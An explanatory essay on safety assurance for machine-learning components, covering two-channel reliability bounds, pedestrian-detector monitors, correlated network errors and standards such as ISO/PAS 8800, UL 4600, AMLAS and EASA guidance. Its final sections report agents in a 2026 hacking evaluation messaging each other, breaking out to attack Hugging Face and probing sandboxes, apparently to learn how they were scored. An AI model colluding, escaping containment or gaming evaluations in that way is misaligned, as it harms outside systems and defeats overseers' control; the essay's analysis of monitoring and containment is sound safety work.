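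The first step of the argument depends on how safe a system has to be. Bloomfield and Rushby think that self-driving cars may need to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, because the public won't accept less. They quote Herbert Diess, former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars would be a disaster in Germany, where about 3,200 people now die in traffic each year. Testing can't show that a car meets such a high standard. But if a regulator accepts a car that is somewhat safer than a human driver, a large fleet can collect the evidence needed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing and operating experience count for more when the required failure rate is modest.

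### One in 100,000 from two channels

A simple backup has another advantage, which Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out in 2011. Their system has two channels. Channel A does the full job and is complex, so everyone expects it to fail occasionally. Channel B only brings the system to a safe state, and is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If $p_A$ is the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and $p_B$ is the probability that channel B is not fault-free, then

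$$P(\text{system fails on demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Suppose channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and assessors put the chance that channel B has a fault at 1 in 100. The system's probability of failure on demand is then at most 1 in 100,000.

Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two programs because, as Knight and Leveson found, programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The multiplication is valid here because $p_B$ is the probability that channel B has a fault, not the rate at which it fails. Whether channel B has a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a fault can't be more likely on the demands on which channel A tends to fail. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which a faulty channel B fails every time channel A does.

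The result means that there is a 99% chance that channel B always works, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as 1 demand in 1,000. It doesn't mean that the system will fail once in every 100,000 demands.

Testers still have to measure $p_A$ statistically, but the bound cuts the test to about 3,000 demands without a failure. Testing alone would need about 300,000 to support a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 for the whole system.

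*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that explains the method, sets out its assumptions. The system must have a safe state, and either channel must be able to prevent a dangerous failure alone. Something must reliably recognise when channel A has failed. The tests of channel A must match real use. The assessors' doubts about the two channels must also be independent, and the chapter says they probably aren't, since one misunderstood requirement could spoil both channels. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability $C$ that both channels fail from a common cause:

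$$C + (1 - C)\,p_A\,p_B$$

With $C$ at 1 in 100,000, the result in the example is about 1 in 50,000. With $C$ at 1 in 1,000, it is about 1 in 990, and the second channel adds almost no protection. Once both channels are reasonably good, $C$ therefore matters more than either of them. It is also hard to keep small, because so many failures start in the specification.

Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that doubts about the two channels can be kept independent in one narrow case, when the question is whether a computer finishes its tasks on time. Engineers can measure how long the tasks take on channel A, and calculate the longest possible time for channel B from its code and hardware. A mistake in the measurements then has no obvious connection with a mistake in the calculation. They assume that the deadlines are right,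 so a wrong deadline would still defeat both channels.

### When the monitor has to recognise people

Channel B for the drone needs only the drone's position. For emergency braking, channel B would have to detect and brake for every pedestrian that the learned detector misses. If it uses another learned detector to do this, nobody can claim that the channel might be fault-free, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound implies only that the system is no worse than channel A.

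A monitor that uses the first detector's output has a more obvious weakness. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor will miss her too, even if it checks every planned manoeuvre perfectly against the positions of the cars and people that were detected. Yang and Wang's monitor had the same limitation.

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that perception is difficult without AI and that a monitor may have to use AI. Their position is therefore much stronger for a drone in a fixed block of airspace than for a car in a city.

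There is a good argument for a backup as simple as a radar system that brakes for any large object, with no machine learning. Accidents develop in many ways, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so the backup can work without any model of what led up to the danger. But the radar covers only what is ahead of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted American crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions.

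### What false alarms cost

A radar can't easily tell a cardboard box from something dangerous, so it will sometimes trigger braking for nothing. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit of one in 10 million hours used earlier for ghost braking. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, there will be 100 needless emergency stops every day, and some may cause rear-end collisions. Engineers can make the radar less sensitive, but then it misses more people.

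Bloomfield and Rushby propose a middle layer, modelled on nuclear power stations. A station has an ordinary control system, a limitation system that intervenes gently when conditions drift towards danger, and a shutdown system that acts only when both have failed. In a car, the main system might recognise the cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A separate safety system detects only an unidentified object and changes lanes early, so the emergency brake isn't needed.

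The safety system can use machine learning because its job is only to make emergency stops rarer. If it deals with nine out of ten situations in advance, the 100 unnecessary stops a day become 10. Its developers can check this reduction in ordinary driving because the events involved are frequent. But 10 stops a day is still 1,000 times the limit. The layers also have to be designed together, or the safety system will keep overriding safe manoeuvres.

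### Networks that make the same mistakes

Two perception systems would protect pedestrians very well if, unlike Knight and Leveson's programs, they failed independently.

The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained show how far from independent such failures can be. Each copy was wrong on about 24% of ordinary pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, exactly one of two copies would have been wrong on about 37% of pictures. But whenever exactly one copy is wrong, the two give different answers, and they gave different answers on only 25%. It follows that both copies were wrong on at least 11.6% of pictures, twice the 5.8% that independence would predict. (This assumes that the copies were about as accurate on the pictures in that comparison as on ImageNet overall.)

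So when one copy was wrong, the other was wrong at least 48% of the time. If two pedestrian detectors each missed 1 person in 100 and their misses overlapped that much, both would miss about 1 person in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent.

These copies had the same design and training data, so they are close to the worst case. Networks with different designs, data and sensors should share fewer mistakes, but some scenes are difficult for any system. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the pedestrian whom a human-driven car threw under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such an event. They accept that combined perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they know of no practical way to show that failures are independent, or even to estimate how much the combination helps in a particular case.

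### Several models of the world

Given these difficulties, Bloomfield and Rushby look for ways to make learned perception less of a weak point. Every self-driving car maintains a model of where the road, vehicles and people around it are. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements that differ in how this model is built and in the safeguards around it. The table lists five of these, with their judgement of how strong a safety claim each can support.

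| Arrangement | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, with no monitor | None |
| The same, with a monitor that checks actions against the same model | None |
| The same as the first, with a conventional backup that has its own simple view of the road | Strong, but the backup is crude |
| Several different perception systems that build one shared model, with a monitor on actions | Weak |
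| The same as the previous row, with a conventional backup | Strong, and the backup acts less often |

One suggestion is to give the safety system a simpler model of its own. The main system has to classify an object as a car or a cyclist to predict where it will go. The safety system could treat every object as unidentified and keep a generous distance from it.

The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows why this might help. An Uber test car first detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, as she walked a bicycle across the road. It then classified her as a vehicle, as something else, as a vehicle again and as a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the car never correctly predicted her path. A system that didn't need to classify her could have slowed down for an object in the road. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that simpler models are more trustworthy, but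 concede that this is hard to demonstrate. Two models can also disagree, which brings back the false alarms.

They would rather have one good model that works the way some scientists believe human perception does. An ordinary perception system starts from the latest image and works out what is in it. In predictive processing, their alternative, the car uses its model to predict what each sensor should detect next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. Small errors lead to small corrections, but a large error counts as a surprise, and a second, slower process looks for an explanation. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been following suddenly disappears from view, the second process might conclude that something is blocking the view, such as a white truck that the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds. The car can then slow down or change lanes before it has detected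 the truck.

This design is attractive because prediction errors give the car a continuous check on its own model without anyone labelling the images. But the check works only if the sensors register something the model did not predict. A pedestrian in dark clothes who looks exactly like the predicted dark background causes no prediction error. A child who runs out from behind a parked car does cause one, but the slower process has only a second or two to resolve it before the car reaches her. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for this design and offer no measurements of how often it would fail.

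They also suggest several conventional backups, each for a narrow set of conditions such as forward collisions on motorways below 80 mph. A narrow backup can be better suited to its conditions and should raise fewer false alarms. Something then has to choose which backup to use. In their report they hope this can be done without machine learning, but in their shorter paper of the same year they expect it will probably need some.

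In each of these designs, the strong safety claim comes from the conventional backup and covers only the hazards that the backup can detect. A forward-looking radar does not protect a cyclist whom the car hits while turning. Her safety still depends on the learned perception, and the evidence for its reliability is how often it has failed so far.

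## What standards and regulators now require

Standards committees and regulators keep the existing standards for everything around a learned component and add a new process for the component itself, which does not settle the dispute in favour of any one side. In aviation, they also keep learned components out of the functions whose failure would do the most harm. None of the main documents on machine learning sets a failure rate that the component must meet.

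Most of these documents are also voluntary. The American rule on emergency braking, if it takes effect, will require a car to pass a series of track tests, and a carmaker could meet that requirement without following any standard on machine learning.

### Sorting AI by its role in safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), applies the ideas of IEC 61508 to AI in any industry. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. It assigns each use of AI a usage level based on what the AI does for the safety function.

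| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network that looks for early signs of brake wear |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A tool that writes or checks the braking code |
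| C | Outside the safety system, but can affect it indirectly | A learned driving system in a car with a conventional emergency brake |
| D | Outside the safety system and kept from affecting it | A voice assistant that plays music |

The technology also falls into one of three classes. For class I, engineers can use the existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can list the properties the technology needs, such as robustness, and find methods to achieve them. For class III, nobody knows a suitable set of methods.

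The pedestrian detector is at level A1 because it can trigger the brakes without anyone's approval. Its class is debatable. Its developers can name the properties they want and test for them, which suggests class II. But nobody can check before release that a detector will recognise every kind of unfamiliar object, and an assessor who considers this check essential could reasonably choose class III. Engineers have to state their view of the available methods to classify a system, but the classification doesn't establish whether that view is right.

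Bloomfield and Rushby would like most learned components to be at Level C, where a conventional system is responsible for safety. The learned component still affects how often accidents happen. If the conventional brake fails on one demand in 1,000, and the learned driving system needs it to prevent an accident once every 1,000 hours, an accident happens about once in a million hours. If the driving system needs it every 100 hours, accidents are ten times as frequent, even with the same brake.

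ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will set requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will apply to all types of AI and include details on machine learning. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German entry for the first part, describes it as a document to be used with the existing functional safety standards. The SILs and their failure rates would therefore still come from standards such as IEC 61508 and apply to the whole safety function. Voting on a committee draft of the third part, a collection of worked examples, closed in April 2026.

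### How three standards divide a braking system

For cars, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable, and ISO 21448 covers a detector that works as built but still misses people. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers how developers make the detector good enough.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as an extension of the V-model. Developers identify the hazards specific to the AI's behaviour and define where the AI component begins and ends. They check the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and they monitor the component once it is on the road. Most of the new material concerns data and monitoring. The hazard analysis and the V-model are inherited, and ISO devoted part of the draft to applying ISO 26262 when developing AI systems. ISO/TS 5083 builds on these standards for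 cars that no longer rely on the driver as the fallback.

These standards set no numerical target for the detector itself. At its strictest grade, ISO 26262 recommends fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours, but it gives no such rate for software. ISO 21448 leaves the carmaker to choose an acceptance criterion for the system's behaviour. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers then have to work out what the detector must achieve for the car to meet that criterion. This is the difficult step because the same error rate per image can produce very different numbers of missed pedestrians, as the calculations for 95% image accuracy showed.

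Chen and colleagues also list continuous learning from real-world data as part of the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle. A carmaker can do this by collecting recordings, retraining the network centrally and sending out an update, so each car need not change its own network while driving. After retraining, the carmaker has to decide how much of the evidence for the old network still applies.

Following the standard also does not establish how well its safeguards work. Yang and Wang present their runtime monitor as a certifiable way to meet ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulator runs, a result they calculate is consistent with false alarms in up to 3.6% of runs. No carmaker could sell a monitor that triggers emergency braking if its false alarm rate were anywhere near that high.

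SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) also covers AI used only during development, such as tools that label images automatically. A mistake in such a tool can affect every car through the training data.

### The safety case under UL 4600

The American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published UL 4600, its *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020, with Philip Koopman leading the drafting. UL 4600 concentrates on the finished safety case, whereas other standards mostly prescribe the steps engineers follow. The developer must state its claims about the vehicle, explain why the evidence supports each one, and have an independent assessor review the result.

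Much of the standard consists of prompts, which are things that earlier projects overlooked or that experts expect to cause trouble. A developer has to address each prompt or explain why it doesn't apply. For the pedestrian detector, the developer might have to show that the training images include people who use wheelchairs. Long lists are useful because the usual weakness of a safety case is a hazard that nobody thought of, although the lists can also miss hazards.

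UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds after release. Suppose the developer claims that the car keeps two metres from pedestrians on all but one encounter in 10,000. If the fleet's records show one in 2,000, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the case, even if the cars haven't hurt anyone. The developer also has to choose and defend an acceptable crash rate for the vehicle and an error rate for its detector, since the standard specifies neither.

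A safety case can also make weak evidence look orderly. Chen and colleagues note that developers commonly draw safety cases as diagrams of goals and supporting evidence, and sometimes draw them to document decisions they have already made. The diagram shows which test supports which claim but gives little guidance on whether the test was good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby address this with Assurance 2.0, a method that requires developers to record the objections to each claim and either refute them or accept the remaining doubt.

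### The six steps of AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a free guide to writing the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. SMIRK's developers followed it for their pedestrian detector, which is a worked example of each step.

1. *Scope.* The developers describe the braking system and its operating domain, and take from the hazard analysis the safety requirements that the detector has to help meet.
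2. *Safety requirements.* They turn these into requirements the detector can be tested against, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
3. *Data.* They specify what the images must contain and collect separate sets for development and for final verification.
4. *Learning.* They choose a type of network, train it, and justify their choices.
5. *Verification.* People other than the trainers check the detector against its requirements, using the data set aside for them.
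6. *Deployment.* They put the detector into the braking system, test the two together, and decide how the system will cope with the errors that remain.

Each step produces an argument and some evidence for the safety case, and developers return to an earlier step after a failure. The safety case and the hazard analysis come from established practice, but the requirements for data and the argument about training are new.

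The developers have to justify the 7% figure themselves, since AMLAS doesn't supply it. As an earlier example showed, a detector can meet that figure and still miss every child. The method works only as well as its second step, where somebody has to decide which errors matter and in which conditions.

Chen and colleagues' other reservations are that the evidence is expensive to produce, few tools are available to help, and the method barely covers components that keep learning after release. One of the researchers works for Wayve, a self-driving company that uses a single large network for most of the driving task, so they have a practical interest in methods that scale.

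### Aviation's limits on learned components

Aviation restricts where learned components may be used more tightly than the car industry does. The software levels in DO-178C run from A, for failures with the worst effects, to E. For large airliners, the same effects also have approximate probability limits per flight hour. The last two columns of the table below show the result of applying the $3/p$ rule to those limits and who has allowed learned components at each level.

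| Level | Worst effect | Permitted rate per hour | Hours without a failure needed as evidence | Open to learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | Nobody yet |
| B | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | Nobody yet |
| C | Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | EASA guidance, draft SAE and EUROCAE standard |
| D | Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | As for C, and one FAA project |

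The rates apply to the effect on the aircraft, whatever combination of parts causes it, and not to the software alone.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would all save money if the two regulators agreed. The paper reports that EASA excludes levels A and B because there is too little operating experience and no accepted method for those levels. The table suggests another good reason to stop at level C. A hundred simulated copies running at once could complete the 300,000 hours for level C in about four months, but would need more than 3,000 years for the 3 billion hours for level A. Neither regulator gives this reason, and the simulation would have to match real flight, but up to level C testers can at least run enough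 hours to collect evidence for the whole permitted failure rate.

EASA also won't lower the level of a learned component simply because it is a small part of a larger system. This limits what an applicant can gain by surrounding the component with conventional safeguards. The applicant would have to show that the safeguards make the effect of a failure less severe.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

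EASA's central idea is learning assurance. This means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and works on new data. EASA keeps the V-model for the aircraft system and adds a second V below it for data, training and testing, so the diagram looks like a W. Applicants must document how they produced each version of the network, from the raw data to the finished parameters. They must also explain the network's outputs to the engineers who check it and, in a form that suits the moment, to the pilots who rely on those outputs.

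So far EASA has accepted only offline supervised learning, in which the developers freeze the network before it enters service. If they later change the computer the network runs on, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

EASA grades AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist them, level 2 systems work with them as a team, and level 3 systems automate more fully. A higher level does not necessarily mean more danger, since a level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice about terrain could be more dangerous than a level 3 system that sorts maintenance records.

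In November 2025 EASA proposed its first rules on AI, partly because the EU's AI Act requires aviation law to take account of its provisions on high-risk systems. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the proposal also allows for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. The proposal covers EASA's AI levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public had commented by March and EASA had yet to respond. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Until the rules are final, it handles applications individually, based on its guidance.

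A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment until August would also extend that guidance to level 3, to symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The learning need not continue in service, since developers could train a flight controller in a simulator and then freeze it. However, its training would have no labelled right answers for an assessor to check.

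### The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE

In 2021 a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explaining why existing aviation standards could not be relied on for AI. The committee has since been writing a new standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

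The first edition goes no higher than level C and covers only supervised learning by networks that don't change in service. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe these limits as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The edition also excludes security and human factors, so an applicant would need to address adversarial inputs some other way. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

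The standard adds a layer between the analysis of the aircraft's hazards, which engineers do much as before, and the code that runs the network, to which DO-178C still applies. In the new layer, engineers treat one or more networks and the software that prepares their inputs and outputs as a single unit with its own requirements. They also have to check that the network behaves on the aircraft's computer as it did on the computers used for training. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that testing the pieces separately can't show this.

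SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect. They also describe safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds, with some error accepted. The two are compatible if "correct" means that the network stays within its permitted errors, but a reader used to conventional software could easily think it means that the network is always right. The standard leaves the acceptable number of errors to system-level requirements.

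### The FAA starts with one small network

The FAA published its roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The agency prefers to approve particular projects before writing general rules. Applicants use the existing process wherever it works, and the FAA agrees with them on new kinds of evidence case by case. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and its first approvals are for learned AI.

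Its pilot project was a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computing, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the conditions of use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved that approach at level D.

This is a sensible place to start, but it is an unusually favourable case for machine learning. The network stands in for an existing algorithm, so engineers can use that algorithm to get the right answer for any input they choose. Nobody has such an algorithm for recognising pedestrians. The approval therefore suggests that the paperwork can be done, but gives less reason to think the same evidence would be enough for a component that has to interpret camera images.

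The FAA comes closest to asking for numbers about the component itself, though it leaves applicants to propose the values. It expects them to set requirements for properties of the finished network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly. They then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

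### Can a safety assessment include a network's error rate?

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) appeared before most of these documents. The white paper came from DEEL, a French and Canadian research project, and its contributors included engineers from Airbus, Renault and the French railways. The first of its seven challenges is probabilistic assessment, which concerns whether engineers can adapt the calculations they use for hardware failures to the errors of a learned component.

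Machine learning has been described as fundamentally stochastic, meaning it involves chance. Once a network's weights are fixed, the chance comes from which inputs it receives, so any error rate in a safety assessment applies to a particular operational profile, the mix of inputs expected in use. The rate at which solder cracks, by contrast, depends mostly on heat and vibration.

Delseny and colleagues separate three sources of error. The chosen kind of network may be unable to represent the right answers. The training examples are only a sample of what the network will meet. And the training procedure may stop before it finds the best parameters. Statistical theory can put a limit on the error that comes from having only a sample. For a network with $k$ parameters of 32 bits each, trained on $m$ independent examples, one simple limit with 95% confidence is

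$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{32k \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2m}}$$

With a million parameters and a million examples, the square root is about 3.3. The formula then guarantees only that the error rate is below 330%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 110 billion examples. Researchers have found much tighter limits for some networks, but all such limits assume that the examples come from the same conditions as later use.

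EASA nevertheless made such limits an objective of its guidance, and funded a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways to meet it. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive tests. Tests on fresh data avoid the problem in the formula because the number of parameters no longer matters. Testing a model on a million independent images without an error supports an error rate below about three in a million. But engineers still have to convert errors per image into failures per hour, and show that the test images resemble those encountered in service.

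Methods that combine test results with earlier confidence, such as those of Zhao and colleagues, help with part of the DEEL question. The aviation documents have mostly postponed the rest by excluding levels A and B, where the permitted failure rates are too low to verify by testing.

### Procedures without a track record

The main criticism of these documents is that they describe procedures without evidence that the procedures produce safe components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has this concern about ARP6983 because the draft focuses more on how developers work than on evaluating the finished network. Chen and colleagues write that self-driving companies can't rely on standards alone when nobody has validated those standards for such new technology.

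Littlewood and Strigini made the same complaint about IEC 61508 in 2011, so it isn't specific to learned components. A defender could add that a new standard can't have a record before anyone uses it. DO-178C's predecessors had no record when they were introduced, and airliners still became extremely safe.

That defence is weaker for a learned component, because code review can't supply separate evidence about the finished product. Delseny and colleagues also point out that engineers and regulators developed standards such as DO-178C carefully and incrementally. Europe is writing much of its machine learning standard before it has experience with the technology. The FAA is collecting that experience, but has no standard to test.

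Some of the individual steps are supported by evidence. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, for example, support testing each trained network separately. But nobody has shown that completing all the steps for level C produces components that fail less than once in 100,000 hours. Regulators could start to find out by requiring companies to publish how often their approved components give wrong outputs. An altitude adviser at level D would be a good first case, since its mistakes should mostly waste fuel and the pilots can record them.

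## General-purpose models without a fixed task

A large language model has no fixed task, and its developers don't know in advance all the settings it will be used in, whereas a pedestrian detector has one task and is built for known kinds of road. The language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and people use it for whatever it turns out to be good at. One person may use it to draft a contract, and another may use the same model to find out how much of a medicine to take. Developers can also turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a program that runs code, and letting it carry out long tasks by itself.

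The reasons for accepting learned components on their failure rates apply even more strongly to general-purpose models, which also learn from examples and are covered even less by conventional methods. But the conclusion is weaker for these models, because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate without knowing which occasions to count, and a measured rate is of little use if the model behaves differently during tests.

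### Steps that need a known use

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides conventional safety engineering into eight steps and notes which ones AI makes difficult. Some steps are difficult for all machine learning, and others only for general-purpose models, because developers don't know what products these models will become part of.

| Step | Example for an autopilot | Difficult for |
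|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather and the sensors | General-purpose models |
| 2. System requirements | Keep the altitude within a set range | General-purpose models |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Identify dangers such as the nose dropping without a command | General-purpose models |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set tolerable failure rates | General-purpose models |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | General-purpose models |
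| 6. System specification | Describe how the autopilot works | All machine learning |
| 7. Verification | Show that the finished system meets its requirements | All machine learning |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that the other steps were enough | Depends on the other steps |

Hazard analysis carried over to the pedestrian detector almost unchanged because engineers knew it would be in a car. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what system it will be part of. This is a serious problem because Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures of modern aircraft, including the 737 MAX, to step 5, sometimes together with earlier steps, and none to step 7. Engineers made those mistakes even though they knew which aircraft they were designing.

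A model without a known use also has no operational profile, so its overall failure rate means little. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong answers to 1 in 100 questions about drug doses and to 1 in 100,000 other questions. If 1% of all questions are about doses, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,000. For a hospital that uses it only for dose questions, the rate is 1 in 100.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through all eight steps for a range of representative applications. They consider borrowing the nuclear industry's "design basis events", the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, but doubt that anyone could list enough such events for AI. They also criticise the safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for concentrating on catastrophes caused by malicious users without explaining how those cases were chosen.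 Small risks also matter when a model has many users. If one conversation in ten million leads to an injury, a billion conversations a day lead to 100 injuries a day.

### Khlaaf's operating domain for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, asks which established methods could help. She first separates safety from alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values. She argues that a safety engineer would treat alignment as a system requirement. For example, a self-driving car may be required to get into the correct lane for its turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross into a lane if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash, so a well-aligned model would still need a hazard analysis.

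Khlaaf rejects methods that calculate safety from the failure rates of individual parts, because a model's failures are systematic. Security methods are not a substitute, because they protect a system from outside threats, and safety engineering has to keep the system from harming its surroundings. She prefers methods that start from the whole system, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which grades each hazard by severity and likelihood.

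She finds two limits to these methods. Engineers can't easily set a tolerable risk for a hazard when they can't quantify the failures that lead to it. And the techniques that usually give confidence in software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, don't transfer to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

She proposes defining an operating domain for each intended use, as carmakers do. The domain has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors check the combinations for hazards. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training images underrepresent some groups, so it may miss cancers on darker skin. Her template lists this hazard as 2B, meaning critical and probable.

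Khlaaf doesn't specify how to determine likelihoods, so the "probable" in that grade has to come from judgement or separate data. Her method restores much of the hazard analysis for a company that knows what it will use a model for, but it doesn't produce a failure rate.

Writing down an operating domain also doesn't keep a model inside it. The drone in the earlier example had a conventional monitor that could measure its distance from the boundary. A hospital might permit questions about appointments and forbid questions about doses, but the filter that tells them apart would probably be another learned component.

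### Safety cases for general-purpose models

A safety case can combine many kinds of evidence, so it might seem a better fit for a general-purpose model than a single failure rate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the more traditional definition, which covers only deployment in a given context. Extending safety cases to development requires developers to argue that a system is safe enough before anyone uses it.

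In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and wrote reusable templates for safety cases. They found that many existing ones compare a new system with an old one without establishing how safe the old one was. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

Under their templates, a developer can claim that a system is acceptably safe, is no worse than an alternative, is safe within stated limits, or lacks the ability or access to cause some harm. The developer can support these claims with test results, comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, proofs, records from use and studies of the network's internal workings. A template can include a limit on the rate of harm and a confidence level, but the developer has to supply both values.

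Lee and colleagues tried this approach on a government system for scoring contract bids. Normally two people score each bid. In the trial, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, replaced one of them. Because nobody knows the correct score for a bid, they measured how often the reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate was 2.8% for a person paired with the model and 3.0% for two people. They concluded that the new process was no worse than the old one and that it met a 5% limit with 95% confidence.

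The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. If each bid counts as one observation, a 95% interval around 2.8% runs from about 1% to 6%, which includes rates above the limit, though several scores per bid could narrow it. The difference of 0.2 points is also far too small to show which process is more consistent. Neither figure is a failure probability, because two reviewers can agree on an unfair score. For example, a model that favoured the same well-known suppliers as the human reviewer would do well on this measure.

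### The July 2026 breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published reports on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation scored them.

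The incident shows why testers shouldn't assume that agents fail independently. Suppose they had tested agents one at a time and found that one in 1,000 attacks an outside system. Among 1,200 independent agents, they should expect about one attacker, and the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a million. That calculation doesn't hold if agents can recruit one another. This differs from the case of Knight and Leveson's programs, which never sent each other messages and failed together because some inputs were hard for all of them.

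It also contradicts the assumption that a system doesn't look for gaps in its safeguards. A pedestrian detector makes mistakes on some images, but it doesn't search for them. Ordinary software might trigger a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, once in a million runs, but an agent that searches for a way out may find the flaw on its first run.

In the earlier formula for attacks, $(1-q)p + qs$, the share of attacked encounters $q$ depended on what outsiders wanted to do. For an agent, $q$ and the success rate $s$ also depend on its training. More training can change both, so a sandbox's success in containing one version of a model is weak evidence that it will contain the next.

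### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI responded by pausing some training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that the largest planned run would wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment. On 28 September the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

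The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment training, containment and monitoring that apply only to reinforcement learning, not deployment. Developers would review training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating. They would use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes and find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitors would have to alert a person and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

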